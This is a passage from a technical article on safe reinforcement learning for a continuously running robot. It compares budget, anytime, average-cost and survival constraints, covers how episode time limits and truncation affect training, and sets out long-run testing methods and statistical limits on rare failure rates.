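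Setting $\gamma_s$ below 1 causes a different problem, because the budget is divided by $\gamma_s$ at each step and any unused part grows. At $\gamma_s = 0.99$, the discounted equivalent of the usual limit is 2.5, and a budget that starts there passes 100 after 368 safe steps, or about 18 seconds. The robot can then be unsafe on every later step without exhausting the budget, since permanent harm has a discounted cost of at most 100. Policy B, which blocks the fire exit after a minute, would satisfy this constraint. The same growth may explain why PPOSauté, the version of this method in CRAX, had costs close to those of an unconstrained agent at budget discounts of 0.95 and 0.99.

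A policy trained this way can also adapt to different budgets. Sootla and colleagues trained one policy with starting budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100, and it kept to budgets of 40 and 80 more reliably than a policy trained only at 60. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) presents a method that adjusts the starting budget automatically during training to reduce violations while the policy learns. With a policy that adapts to different budgets, an operator could issue a new budget every morning, but the robot could then use up one day's budget just before the reset and the next day's just after it.

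### Budgets that must hold at every moment

McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, require the running total to stay within the budget $B$ at every step of a run of length $H$:

$$P\left(\sum_{t=1}^{k} c_t \le B \ \text{ for every } k \le H\right) = 1.$$

If costs can't be negative, an anytime constraint is the same as a limit on the final total. The two differ when the robot can regain budget. McMahan and Zhu give the example of a car, with fuel use as the cost, the tank's capacity as the budget, and refuelling as a negative cost. A limit on the final total would let the car run out of fuel halfway and refuel later. For the example robot's battery, an anytime constraint makes sense however long the deployment lasts, because recharging keeps the total from growing indefinitely.

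Their main planning method does need a fixed horizon, however. Starting from a total cost of zero, it lists every combination of state and running total that the robot could reach without risking going over the budget, then plans over those combinations. If costs are 0 or 1 and the budget is 25, the list stays manageable because only 26 totals are possible. With finely graded costs such as wear, the number of totals can double at every step. McMahan and Zhu prove that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. The proof relies on the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit.

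Their approximate method rounds the running total to multiples of a small unit. The rounding errors add up over the run's $H$ steps, so keeping the total error below $\epsilon$ requires a unit of $\epsilon/H$. For a year of the example robot's work and an error of at most 1, the unit would be about $5\times10^{-9}$. In tests on problems with one state and two actions, solving for a 100-step horizon took two seconds, and the time grew roughly with the cube of the horizon. At that rate, solving for a 1,000-step episode would take about half an hour, and solving for a working day would take about 12,000 years.

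### Limiting the long-run average

The long-run average cost avoids choosing a horizon. For a policy $\pi$ it is

$$J_C(\pi) = \lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} c_t\right].$$

A limit of 0.025 would accept policy A and reject policy B, no matter how late B reaches the fire exit.

Training a neural network under such a limit takes more than setting the discount factor to 1, as Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024), in *ACPO*, show. Their starting point is constrained policy optimisation, which uses data from the current policy $\pi$ to predict how a changed policy $\pi'$ will perform. The method relies on a bound on the change in discounted reward, $J_\gamma$. Multiplying it by $1-\gamma$ converts it to a reward per step:

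$$(1-\gamma)\left[J_\gamma(\pi')-J_\gamma(\pi)\right] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\left[A_\gamma^\pi(s,a)\right] - \frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[D(\pi',\pi)\right].$$

The advantage $A_\gamma^\pi(s,a)$ is how much better action $a$ is than the current policy's average in state $s$. Its expectation uses the new policy's actions in the states that the current policy visits. The last term allows for the error that arises because the new policy will visit somewhat different states. In that term, $D$ is the total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities (half the sum of the absolute differences), and $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute value of the new policy's expected advantage in any state.

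As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the left side approaches the change in long-run average reward, but the factor $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ grows without limit. It is 198 at $\gamma = 0.99$, 1,998 at 0.999, and about 1.15 million when the effective horizon is one working day. In the limit, the lower bound on the change in reward is minus infinity, which guarantees nothing. The matching upper bound for cost becomes infinite, so it no longer limits how much an update can increase the average cost.

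### ACPO's replacement bound

For the average criterion, Agnihotri and colleagues measure each outcome relative to the long-run average. The value of a state becomes the total reward above or below that average after starting there, and the advantage $\bar A^\pi$ compares actions on this basis. Then

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\left[\bar A^\pi(s,a)\right],$$

where $d_{\pi'}$ gives the fraction of time that the new policy spends in each state. This equation is exact, but $d_{\pi'}$ is unknown until the new policy has run. Using the old policy's $d_\pi$ instead causes an error of at most $2\epsilon D(d_{\pi'},d_\pi)$.

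The remaining step is to show that a small change in the policy causes only a small change in the states it visits. Agnihotri and colleagues give the bound

$$D(d_{\pi'},d_\pi) \le \sigma^*\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}\left[D(\pi',\pi)\right], \qquad \sigma^*=\max_\pi\max_{i\ge2}\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\lambda_{\pi,i}}}.$$

The numbers $\lambda_{\pi,i}$ for $i\ge2$ are the eigenvalues, other than 1, of the transition probability matrix under policy $\pi$. As with the walking machines, an eigenvalue close to 1 means the influence of the robot's starting state fades slowly. The factor that grew without limit is now $2\sigma^*$, which depends on how quickly this influence fades.

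A two-room example shows that the square root in $\sigma^*$ makes this bound too optimistic. In either room, one action takes the robot to the other room with probability 0.01, and a second action does so with probability 0.9. The old policy always uses the first action. The new policy differs only in room 1, where it uses the second action 1.12% of the time, which doubles the chance of leaving to 0.02. The share of time spent in room 1 falls from a half to a third, a distance of 0.167, but the formula allows at most 0.040. Without the square root, the limit is 0.28, which holds. The general approach therefore seems sound, but it needs a larger constant for slow systems.

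The bound's assumption that the system is ergodic matters more for safety. Ergodic here means that under every policy the robot can eventually get from any state to any other and doesn't move in a fixed cycle. This assumption excludes broken wheels, injured people and any other harm that the robot can't undo.

### Results for ACPO

Each ACPO update maximises the predicted average reward while keeping the predicted average cost within the limit and the new policy close to the old one. If no such update exists, ACPO takes a recovery step, as constrained policy optimisation does. In the recommended setting, this step is also designed to give up some reward, because unsafe behaviour tends to earn reward in these tasks.

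Agnihotri and colleagues compared ACPO with five other methods, including constrained policy optimisation and PCPO, both at $\gamma = 0.999$. In the Gather task, the robot collects green balls and should avoid red ones. With a simple point robot, ACPO's average reward was 52.5% higher than with constrained policy optimisation and 36.1% higher than with PCPO, without more violations. With a four-legged ant, the gains were 41.1% and 61.5%, and ACPO met the cost limit. ACPO violated the limit more often in two traffic-control tasks with larger state spaces, but Agnihotri and colleagues still judged it the best method there.

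These experiments show that the average criterion can work well as a training objective, even when evaluation runs are the usual length. They don't show that ACPO prevents late harm, because each evaluation run lasted only 1,000 steps, too short to detect policy B's harm.

### Average-cost methods since ACPO

Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, combine the average criterion with a running total. For a limit of 0.025, their total changes by

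$$z_{t+1} = z_t + c_t - 0.025,$$

apart from a small rounding step. It rises by 0.975 with each unsafe step and falls by 0.025 with each safe one. The algorithm divides a run of $T$ steps into about $\sqrt T$ stretches for planning, but it carries $z$ across every boundary, so the robot never gets a fresh budget.

The reward at each step becomes $r_t + \Phi(z_t) - \Phi(z_{t+1})$, where $\Phi$ is a penalty function. $\Phi$ is zero when $z \le 0$. For positive $z$, it curves upwards at first and then rises linearly. Over a whole run, the intermediate penalties cancel, leaving the sum of the original rewards minus $\Phi(z_{T+1})$. The linear growth keeps the penalty on any one step bounded, whereas the theory of Sauté RL uses an infinite penalty.

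Since only the final balance counts, safe behaviour builds up credit. After a working day without violations, the example robot would have $z = -14{,}400$ and could then be unsafe continuously for over 12 minutes before any penalty began. That satisfies an average-cost limit, but a designer who objects to long violations would also need a limit over a rolling window.

Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total cost above the limit grows no faster than about $\sqrt T$, so the average excess per step shrinks towards zero. Earlier efficient methods for the same class of problems guaranteed about $T^{2/3}$ at best. Over the example robot's year, $\sqrt T$ is about 14,500 and $T^{2/3}$ about 354,000. But the guarantee includes a factor of $S^2A$ for $S$ states and $A$ actions. With ten states and two actions, this raises 14,500 to 2.9 million, more than half of the 5.26 million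 unsafe steps that the limit permits.

Their experiment used a small chain of states and ran for 32,000 steps, equivalent to 27 minutes of the example robot's work. The total cost above the limit grew more and more slowly under their algorithm, but at a steady rate under two older methods.

The proof requires only weak communication, a weaker assumption than ergodicity. It allows a policy to trap the robot in one part of the state space as long as another policy could get it out, so policy B no longer violates the assumption. Permanent damage that a careful robot could avoid still violates it, because no policy can return the robot to its undamaged states.

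*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) solves a discounted problem and then bounds how far the resulting policy's long-run average can fall short of the constraint. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) considers the worst case over a set of possible environments. If any constraint is violated, each update reduces the largest violation; otherwise, it works on the main objective. This algorithm could suit a robot with separate limits for several kinds of harm.

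### Why a catastrophe can have zero average cost

If the robot hits one person in its first hour and never hits anyone again, its average cost over $N$ steps is $1/N$, which goes to zero as $N$ grows. The average also goes to zero for any other finite number of collisions. McMahan and Zhu make a similar point about their own setting, where every policy has a long-run average cost of zero whether or not it respects the budget. An average-cost method therefore can't find the policies that respect it.

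Recording the cost differently doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a failure is permanent and costs 1 on every later step. The expected average cost is then the probability that the robot ever fails. With any constant hazard rate above zero, that probability is 1, whether the robot typically lasts a minute or a century.

The average is informative if the robot returns to work after each failure, because it then equals the number of failures per step. A 1% yearly risk corresponds to an average of about $4.8\times10^{-11}$, roughly 500 million times lower than the benchmark's 0.025. Long-run averages therefore suit recurring harms that people can tolerate at some steady rate.

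### Requiring survival over a fixed time

For irreversible harm, the designer can limit the probability that it happens at all. A joint chance constraint requires that, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, all of the next $L$ steps are safe. As with the shield's risk budgets, the permitted risk per step shrinks as $L$ grows. With a constant hazard rate and $\epsilon = 0.01$, it is about $10^{-5}$ for 1,000 steps and $1.7\times10^{-8}$ for a working day, and it is zero for an endless run.

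Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, apply a constraint of this type to a robot that doesn't know its exact position. The robot maintains a belief, a probability distribution over the states it might be in, and updates it with each observation. Zhitnikov and Indelman object that the usual chance constraint averages over all the observations the robot might make, which can hide a dangerous situation among many harmless ones. They require instead that

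$$P\left(\prod_{i=k}^{k+L}\mathbf 1\left\{P(x_i \text{ is safe}\mid b_i)\ge\delta\right\}=1\right)\ge1-\epsilon,$$

where $b_i$ is the belief at step $i$ and $x_i$ the true state. The indicator $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so a single unsafe belief makes the whole product zero.

An acceptable belief still leaves a chance of up to $1-\delta$ that the robot is in an unsafe state. By the union bound, the probability of entering an unsafe state during a sequence of $L$ beliefs is at most $\epsilon + L(1-\delta)$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.999$, this bound is 3% for 20 beliefs, or one second of the example robot's work. For 1,000 beliefs it exceeds 1, so it no longer limits the probability.

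A planner usually looks a fixed number of steps ahead and moves this horizon forward as the robot acts. A robot that always has a 99% chance of surviving the next 1,000 steps therefore passes the check every time, even though it will almost certainly fail within a day, as calculated earlier.

### Stochastic decision horizons

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) builds survival into the training objective. After every step, an imaginary process continues with probability $\alpha = e^{-\lambda c}$, where $c$ is the step's cost and $\lambda$ sets how severe a violation is. The process always continues after a safe step. At $\lambda = 0.2$, it has a 0.82 probability of continuing after an unsafe step with a cost of 1.

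The critic then learns from the equation

$$Q(s,a) = \alpha(s,a)\,r(s,a) + \gamma\,\alpha(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s',a')\right].$$

The constraint requires the process to survive, with at least a chosen probability, until a random stopping time set by the discount factor. A violation reduces both the immediate reward and the weight of all later rewards. The usual Lagrangian penalty becomes a constant bonus $\eta$ added to the reward at every step. The process receives this bonus only while it survives, so the bonus encourages survival. If the designer accepts a fixed $\eta$, the algorithm doesn't have to adjust a penalty during training.

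This objective can rank policies very differently than a limit on total cost does. Of the earlier policies with a mean cost of 25, one makes 25 brief contacts in every episode and another is unsafe throughout one episode in 40. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the first has a probability of $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, of surviving a full episode, and the second has a probability of 97.5%. Once survival is unlikely, further violations hardly change its probability, and Milosevic and colleagues prove that the expected cost can grow without limit while the survival probability stays the same.

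They tested the method on three simulated humanoids with 18, 22 and 90 muscles. Violations included straying from the target walking speed and exerting a ground force above 1.3 times body weight. The process ended only in the reward calculation, and the simulated body kept walking. The resulting gaits matched recorded human motion about as well as those of a specialised method, and the two methods' best scores were within two percentage points of each other on every model. On the 90-muscle humanoid, the new method reached its best score after 21 million steps instead of 90 million.

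The results on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks were mixed. On the Point robot's Goal task, one variant had a mean cost of 23.3 after 3 million steps, under the limit of 25, but neither variant met the limit after 1 million. On the Car robot's Button task, a version with fixed $\lambda$ either exceeded the limit or lost most of its reward. Milosevic and colleagues say that tasks with a true cumulative budget may need a method that tracks it, and that their own method gives no hard guarantee against unsafe actions.

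For irreversible harm, a designer could set $\alpha$ to zero on any step that injures someone, so that the process ends exactly when the real failure occurs. But the method would still have the short horizon of discounted training, which is about five seconds at $\gamma = 0.99$.

### Matching the constraint to the harm

The example robot needs several of these constraints at once, each with its own cost signal, because with a single combined cost, scraping fewer shelves could offset a collision with a person. The designer can require zero cost for the most serious harms if a policy exists that meets this requirement and still does the job.

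| Kind of harm | Example | Suitable constraint | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring and minor | Clipping a marked-off area | Long-run average cost | Long bursts, and serious events that happen only a few times |
| Recurring, worse in bursts | Blocking a doorway | Rolling window | The severity of each unsafe step |
| Cumulative wear | Wear on the wheels | Lifetime budget included in the robot's observations | How quickly the robot spends the budget, and what it does afterwards |
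| Cumulative but reversible | Battery use | Anytime constraint, with recharging as a negative cost | Sudden harm that doesn't depend on the running total |
| Severe in a single step | Excessive contact force | Per-step limit | Repeated stress just below the limit |
| Irreversible | Injuring a person | Survival probability over the planned lifetime | Differences in severity, and any harm after the first failure |

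## Testing past the time limit and without resets

Episodes of 1,000 steps can't show whether a policy meets the constraints of a continuing task over a working day, whichever constraints the designer chooses. An evaluator has to keep the robot running past the benchmark's time limit. The time limit also needs care during training, because the updates depend on how the software treats what comes after an episode's last step.

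### Termination and truncation

An episode ends either in termination, such as a fall, or in truncation, when something outside the task, usually the time limit, stops a run that would otherwise continue. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, one purpose of time limits is to stop an agent from wandering in circles forever.

A critic has to treat the two endings differently. After a step with cost $c$ that leads to state $s'$, its training target should be

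$$y = \begin{cases} c & \text{after a termination} \\ c+\gamma V(s') & \text{otherwise, including after a truncation.}\end{cases}$$

Using the critic's estimate $V(s')$ in the target is called bootstrapping. A common mistake is to omit it after truncation as well as termination, which trains the critic to predict no costs beyond the time limit. *Handling Time Limits*, a page in the documentation for Gymnasium, a standard interface between agents and simulated tasks, warns against this. Since version 0.26, the interface has reported termination and truncation separately.

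Suppose the example robot blocks a fire exit during the last 100 steps of every training episode, at a cost of 1 per step, and would stay there indefinitely. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the correct discounted cost is 100. For a critic that makes the mistake and has no information about the remaining time, the cost appears to end on one of those 100 steps. Its estimate converges to the solution of $V = 1+0.99\gamma V$, about 50. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the correct value is 1,000 and the critic's estimate is 91. The error therefore gets worse when a designer raises the discount factor to give later harm more weight.

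A genuine termination can also leave cost uncounted. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues end the episode when the torso of a legged robot leaves a set range of heights or angles. A robot that falls at step 100 can therefore incur cost for only a tenth of the full episode. Their Pathway task partly addresses this by adding a separate cost for falling. In a real building, the fallen robot might lie in a corridor for an hour, and the designer has to include that harm in the cost of the fall.

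### Learning an endless task from short episodes

In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues distinguish tasks that really end at a fixed time from tasks where the limit exists only for training. For the first kind, they add the remaining time to the agent's observations. For the second, they bootstrap at the time limit.

One of their examples shows how an agent can gain by postponing harm until after the limit. The agent starts in state A, where it can wait for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B is a trap that gives −1 on every later step. If the episode ends after $T$ steps, the best policy is to wait for $T-1$ steps and then jump. Without a time limit, jumping would be worse than waiting at any discount factor above 0.5.

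A simulated one-legged hopper learned the same kind of behaviour when Pardo and colleagues trained it on 300-step episodes and included the remaining time in its observations. It jumped forward just before the limit to gain distance, and would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

For endless tasks, bootstrapping at the time limit worked much better than treating the limit as a termination. Pardo and colleagues trained the hopper and a two-legged walker on 300-step episodes, then tested them in episodes of up to a million steps. PPO with bootstrapping earned considerably more reward than standard PPO, even when standard PPO was trained on 1,000-step episodes. In another test, a hopper trained on 200-step episodes learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours of simulated time.

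Short training episodes therefore don't rule out long-lasting behaviour. But these tests measured reward, and a million steps is less than two working days for the example robot. Bootstrapping works only if the critic reliably estimates the value of the last state. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states widely, because an agent that always starts in the same place may not reach some states before the time limit.

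### How current software handles the limit

OmniSafe (2023), a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, handles truncation correctly in its code for methods such as PPO. When an episode times out, the code bootstraps both the reward and the cost from the final observation, so training accounts for costs after the limit. The reported score still excludes those costs, because the code records the episode's total cost at the timeout and then resets the counter.

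Other software has also mishandled truncated episodes. An issue report, *BraxAutoResetWrapper discards terminal observation, breaking correct value bootstrapping on truncation*, describes a component that resets simulated robots automatically and discards the last observation, which the critic needs. MatthewCWeston (2026) proposed a fix for a related fault in the Ray RLlib library. When training was set to rely entirely on the critic's predictions, the library did not use the critic's value for the last observation of truncated episodes.

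A designer can check for such errors with an artificial task that gives a cost of 1 on every step and never terminates. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the cost critic should settle near 100, however short the episodes are. A much lower value suggests the code treats the time limit as a termination.

### When failure is already unavoidable

A robot can be in a state where nothing is wrong yet but failure is certain. Consider a delivery vehicle that enters a 1,500-metre slope at 25 metres per second. At the bottom is a bend that it can take at no more than 15 metres per second. On this slope, full braking reduces its speed by only 0.1 metres per second each second. With speed $v$ and $x$ metres left before the bend, it can slow down in time only if

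$$v^2 \le 15^2 + 0.2x.$$

The highest speed that satisfies this at the top is 22.9 metres per second, so the vehicle is already too fast. Even with full braking all the way down, it reaches the bend after about 70 seconds, at 18 metres per second, and crashes. At 20 steps a second, the crash comes at about step 1,394. A 1,000-step episode ends with the vehicle 375 metres from the bend and a total cost of zero.

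Bootstrapping would account for the crash only if the critic had learned that this final state leads to one. If every training episode starts at the top of the slope, the vehicle never reaches the bend, so the critic has no data on what happens there. Starting some episodes halfway down would provide that data.

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) distinguishes the safe set, which contains every state that meets the constraints now, from a policy's feasible set, which contains only the states from which that policy will keep meeting them forever. The vehicle on the slope is in the safe set but outside every policy's feasible set.

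Their method learns a risk function

$$F(x) = s(x)+\gamma\left(1-s(x)\right)\mathbb{E}\left[F(x')\right],$$

where $s(x)$ measures how unsafe state $x$ is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $x'$ is the next state. If $s$ is simply 0 or 1 and the system has no randomness, $F(x) = \gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation. In theory, $F$ is zero exactly when the state is feasible. In an emergency-braking test, the learned boundary matched the true one over most of the state space, and the trained policy remained feasible from every state tested.

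The slope would be much harder because its crash is far away. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $F$ at the top would be about 0.0000008. In practice, Hao and colleagues use a smooth approximation that makes $F$ slightly positive even in feasible states, so they replace zero with a small threshold. The approximation could easily hide a value as small as the vehicle's $F$.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) ask whether any policy could still avoid failure, rather than whether a particular policy will. They call a situation "winning" if some policy can reach its goal with no chance of ever entering a bad state. Their shield blocks actions that could take the agent into a situation that isn't winning. On the slope, a similar shield would have to slow the vehicle before it reached the top.

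Computing the shield requires a model of which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. A region that the shielded system never leaves is an invariant set and can support proofs without a time limit. Carr and colleagues also gave some agents information about their possible current states but no shield. Those agents still made unsafe choices, because knowing the present state doesn't by itself show where an action will lead.

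### What happens when training has no resets

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, removed time limits and resets from five simulated control tasks. A three-link swimmer and a four-legged ant had to move forward, a humanoid had to stand up, one robot arm had to reach a target, and another had to push an object to a target. The researchers still repositioned the targets and objects periodically, but not the robots. They also widened the range of the ant's leg joints so that it could right itself after flipping over.

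Four standard algorithms, DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO, were each trained ten times on every task for 3 million steps. All four usually learned to push the object reasonably well. No algorithm learned a good policy in most of its runs for the swimmer, the humanoid or the ant. In half of its runs on the reaching task, DDPG found a decent policy but later failed badly.

To find out how much of this was due to the missing resets, they repeated the training with random resets at a probability of 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001 per step. The table shows how much the best of these three settings improved the final reward per step, measured relative to the reward of a random policy.

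| Task | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 370% | 465% | 1,384% | 9% |
| Humanoid standing up | 35% | 47% | 201% | 13% |
| Reaching | not meaningful | 0.6% | 5% | 3% |
| Pushing | 2% | −1% | −0.4% | 0.4% |
| Ant | 37% | 46% | 150% | 34% |

The missing entry is a case where DDPG without resets did worse than the random policy. Very large percentages can also reflect a low starting point, since a policy that barely beats random behaviour has a lot of room to improve.

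Wan and colleagues identified two reasons for the gains, one of which is that resets move an agent out of situations it can't escape by itself. In a run with DDPG, the humanoid's torso stayed near one height and orientation for a long time. Standing up from there was physically possible, but the algorithm didn't explore enough to learn how.

The other reason is that resets keep the agent in familiar states. During a TD3 run without resets, the angle of the swimmer's front tip drifted from 0 to −50 radians, or about eight full turns, within the first million steps. A full turn brings the swimmer back to the same physical position but not to the same observed angle, so the neural network kept receiving inputs unlike any it had received before.

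Wan and colleagues then converted every angle to its equivalent between −π and π, without changing the physics or adding resets. Reward per step, again relative to random behaviour, rose by 1,608% for DDPG, 347% for TD3 and 1,027% for SAC. This is good evidence that the drifting angle values caused much of the problem.

The example robot could have the same fault. If it circles the building clockwise every two minutes and adds up its turns, its recorded heading will reach about 1,500 radians by the end of an 8-hour day, but in a 50-second episode it completes less than half a turn. Distance counters, elapsed time and accumulated position error can also leave the training range, so a designer should check every observation for values that can grow without limit.

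### What carries over to safety

The study measured reward, not safety cost, so its percentages don't measure incident rates. Wan and colleagues also continued the resets while measuring the final reward in the reset variants, so the table doesn't show how a policy trained with resets would perform once they stopped, as happens at deployment. The algorithms also kept learning throughout each run, whereas a deployed robot often has a fixed policy.

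The two explanations seem likely to apply to long deployments too. A fixed policy can get stuck or receive unfamiliar inputs, and either can lead to harm. But the tasks without resets exclude permanent damage, as does Yu and colleagues' proof, so they can't show how such damage builds up.

A second set of experiments, which comes closer to measuring incidents, had no time limit, but the simulator reset the robots when they flipped over or were about to fall. Wan and colleagues compared agents that counted rewards earned after a reset with agents that ignored them. With SAC and a penalty of 10 per reset, a humanoid that counted later rewards needed 163.5 resets in 10,000 steps, while one that ignored them needed 1.4. The first agent also earned more reward per step, 8.0 compared with 6.2. Treating a task as continuing can therefore make falls more frequent if the penalty for them is too small.

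In a follow-up test, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 reduced the humanoid's resets per 10,000 steps from 215.3 to 2.2, with almost no loss of reward before subtracting the penalty. Most other combinations of algorithm and robot also needed fewer resets. Even the humanoid's lower rate would mean about 16 resets an hour at the example robot's pace.

Lengthening the training horizon by raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 reduced performance in most tests. One remedy, reward centring, subtracts an estimate of the average reward from every reward, so the critic doesn't have to learn a large number common to all states. It helped in most tests, but performance still tended to decline as the discount factor rose. A cost critic might gain less, because the average of a rare cost is already close to zero.

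No 2026 study seems to have repeated these experiments with safety costs on comparable robots. Yu and colleagues tracked total cost through a 32,000-step run, but in a small chain of states. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still defines safety as an expected total over a finite horizon and estimates it from separate evaluation runs. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a limit for each action using the remaining budget and time. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) checks whether the remaining budget is enough to complete the task safely. These last two methods do not transfer directly to a robot whose work has no planned end.

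### A long-run test

An evaluator can fill much of this gap by running a long test in an existing simulator. The evaluator first freezes the policy, then disables the time limit and any automatic resets. A policy that observes the remaining time is unsuitable for this test because that input has no meaningful value after the limit. If the robot gets stuck and needs help, the evaluator should record a failure before moving it. Wan and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that gets trapped by cables and asks someone to put it back on its charging dock.

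Each run should last well past the training limit, preferably for at least a full working day. The evaluator divides it into stretches of, say, 1,000 steps and estimates the hazard in stretch $k$ as

$$\hat h_k = \frac{\text{runs with their first failure in stretch } k}{\text{runs that began stretch } k \text{ without a failure}}.$$

The denominator counts only the runs still going, so it shrinks as runs fail. In the earlier two-stage example, 1,000 runs would have about 21 failures in the first stretch and about 48 among the remaining 979 in the second. Dividing by the original 1,000 would understate the later hazard, and after enough failures it would make a constant hazard appear to fall. For minor incidents that don't stop the robot, the evaluator can plot all incidents per hour instead.

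Long runs can also supply starting states for shorter ones. The evaluator saves the complete state of the simulation after one, four and eight hours, including the robot's memory, battery level and any accumulated error, then starts many short runs from each saved state. This gives far more data on late conditions than running every test from the beginning, provided the saved states come from many different long runs.

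Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025) prove a bound in *SPoRt* that shows why testing from fresh starts can't replace testing from states reached late in a long run. The bound applies when the starting distribution changes but the policy, environment and run length stay the same. If the failure probability under the usual starting distribution is at most $\epsilon$, and no state is more than $\alpha_0$ times as likely under the new one, the new failure probability is at most $\alpha_0\epsilon$. If long runs lead to states that a reset never produces, no finite $\alpha_0$ exists and the result gives no bound.

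Evaluators can also use saved states to find when a failure became unavoidable. After a crash, they restart the simulation from progressively earlier points and apply an emergency controller, such as full braking. For the vehicle on the slope, this would prevent the crash only if the restart were far enough before the slope. The test identifies the decision to correct, although a different controller might succeed where this one fails.

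The evaluator should then compare long and short runs with the same total number of steps. Twenty unbroken working days contain 11.52 million steps, the same as 11,520 full episodes. If some short episodes terminate early, the evaluator should run more until the totals match. Both groups also need the same mix of building layouts, because otherwise a few unusually hard buildings could cause a difference between them.

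Conditions should also change within a run, since a robot that can handle a wet floor or a crowd may still fail when a crowd arrives after the floor gets wet. Talele and Byl's walking robot survived forward and backward pushes separately but fell when both were possible. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) studies agents whose tasks change abruptly during learning, but its soft safety constraints tolerate some violations. The evaluator should record the time of each change and plot hazard against both time since the change and time since the reset.

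Fast simulators make much of this testing practical. Tomilin and colleagues ran thousands of simulated robots in parallel on their Goal task and measured about a million steps per second in total. At that rate, 2,048 robots could each complete a 576,000-step working day in about 20 minutes. A year-long run would still take about five days, because the steps within one run must happen in order.

### Reading the results

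Different causes of failure produce different patterns in these tests:

| Hazard over time since reset | Starts from late states, compared with fresh resets | Long runs, compared with short ones | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Same rate | Same rate | A roughly constant hazard |
| High at first, then lower | Lower rate | Fewer incidents | Dangerous starting positions, or a mix of easy and hard layouts |
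| Rises, then levels off | Higher rate | More incidents | Gradual movement into riskier conditions |
| Keeps rising | Higher rate the later the start | Difference grows with run length | Wear, or an observation drifting out of range |
| Near zero, then a jump at a similar time in each run | Higher only if the start is close to the jump | Incidents only in long runs, if the jump comes after the limit | A counter or battery reaching its limit, or a delayed failure like the slope |
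| Jumps after changes in conditions | Depends on the conditions at the start | Similar only if both have the same changes | Poor adaptation to the change |

Repeating runs in each layout distinguishes between the two causes in the second row. If the hazard declines within every layout, dangerous starting positions are the likelier cause. If it stays roughly constant within each layout but differs between layouts, the likelier cause is the mix of layouts.

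A hazard that stays flat over one day may still rise over a year. Returning to the charging dock every night may recharge the robot's battery and correct its position estimate, which would keep battery drain and position error from building up across days. But charging doesn't repair worn wheels or clean the camera, so the evaluator also needs runs that begin with realistic wear from months of use.

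## Estimating failure rates too small to appear in the test

Longer runs and late starting states reveal failures that a 1,000-step episode is too short to show, but a good policy may still complete all of these tests without failing. A test without failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. To show that the rate is low enough for a working robot, however, the evaluator must either run an extremely long test or make failures more common in the test and correct for this afterwards.

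### What a clean record rules out

If episodes are independent, a policy with failure probability $p$ gets through $n$ of them with probability $(1-p)^n$, as before. By the usual convention, a clean record rules out every $p$ that would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time. The largest value left satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

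The 3 is $-\ln 0.05$, rounded up slightly. Statisticians call the result a 95% upper confidence limit.

For the 128 evaluation episodes in CRAX, the limit is 2.3%. The policy's true failure rate may be far lower, but 128 episodes are too few to show it. At 2.3% per episode, the example robot would have about a one-in-700,000 chance of finishing its first working day without a failure.

| Clean episodes | Highest failure probability not ruled out | Chance of failing in a day at that rate | Chance of failing in a year | Time to simulate at a million steps per second |
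|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.023 | 99.9999% | ≈100% | 0.13 s |
| 10,000 | $3\times10^{-4}$ | 16% | ≈100% | 10 s |
| 1 million | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 0.17% | 47% | 17 min |
| 63 million | $4.8\times10^{-8}$ | 0.0028% | 1% | 17 hours |
| 63 billion | $4.8\times10^{-11}$ | 0.0000028% | 0.001% | 2 years |

The fourth row is the target for a 1% yearly risk, and the last is the target for a fleet of a thousand robots.

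A policy that only just meets the target failure rate has a 5% chance of completing such a test without a failure. To do so 95% of the time, a policy needs a failure rate about 58 times lower than the target. An evaluator who wants to allow one failure has to plan for 99 million episodes instead of 63 million.

Retraining the policy after a failure restarts the count, since the result is a different policy. Testing many policies and keeping one that passes also weakens the evidence. If twenty policies all fail at just above the target rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes by luck.

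### Affordable episodes, imperfect simulators

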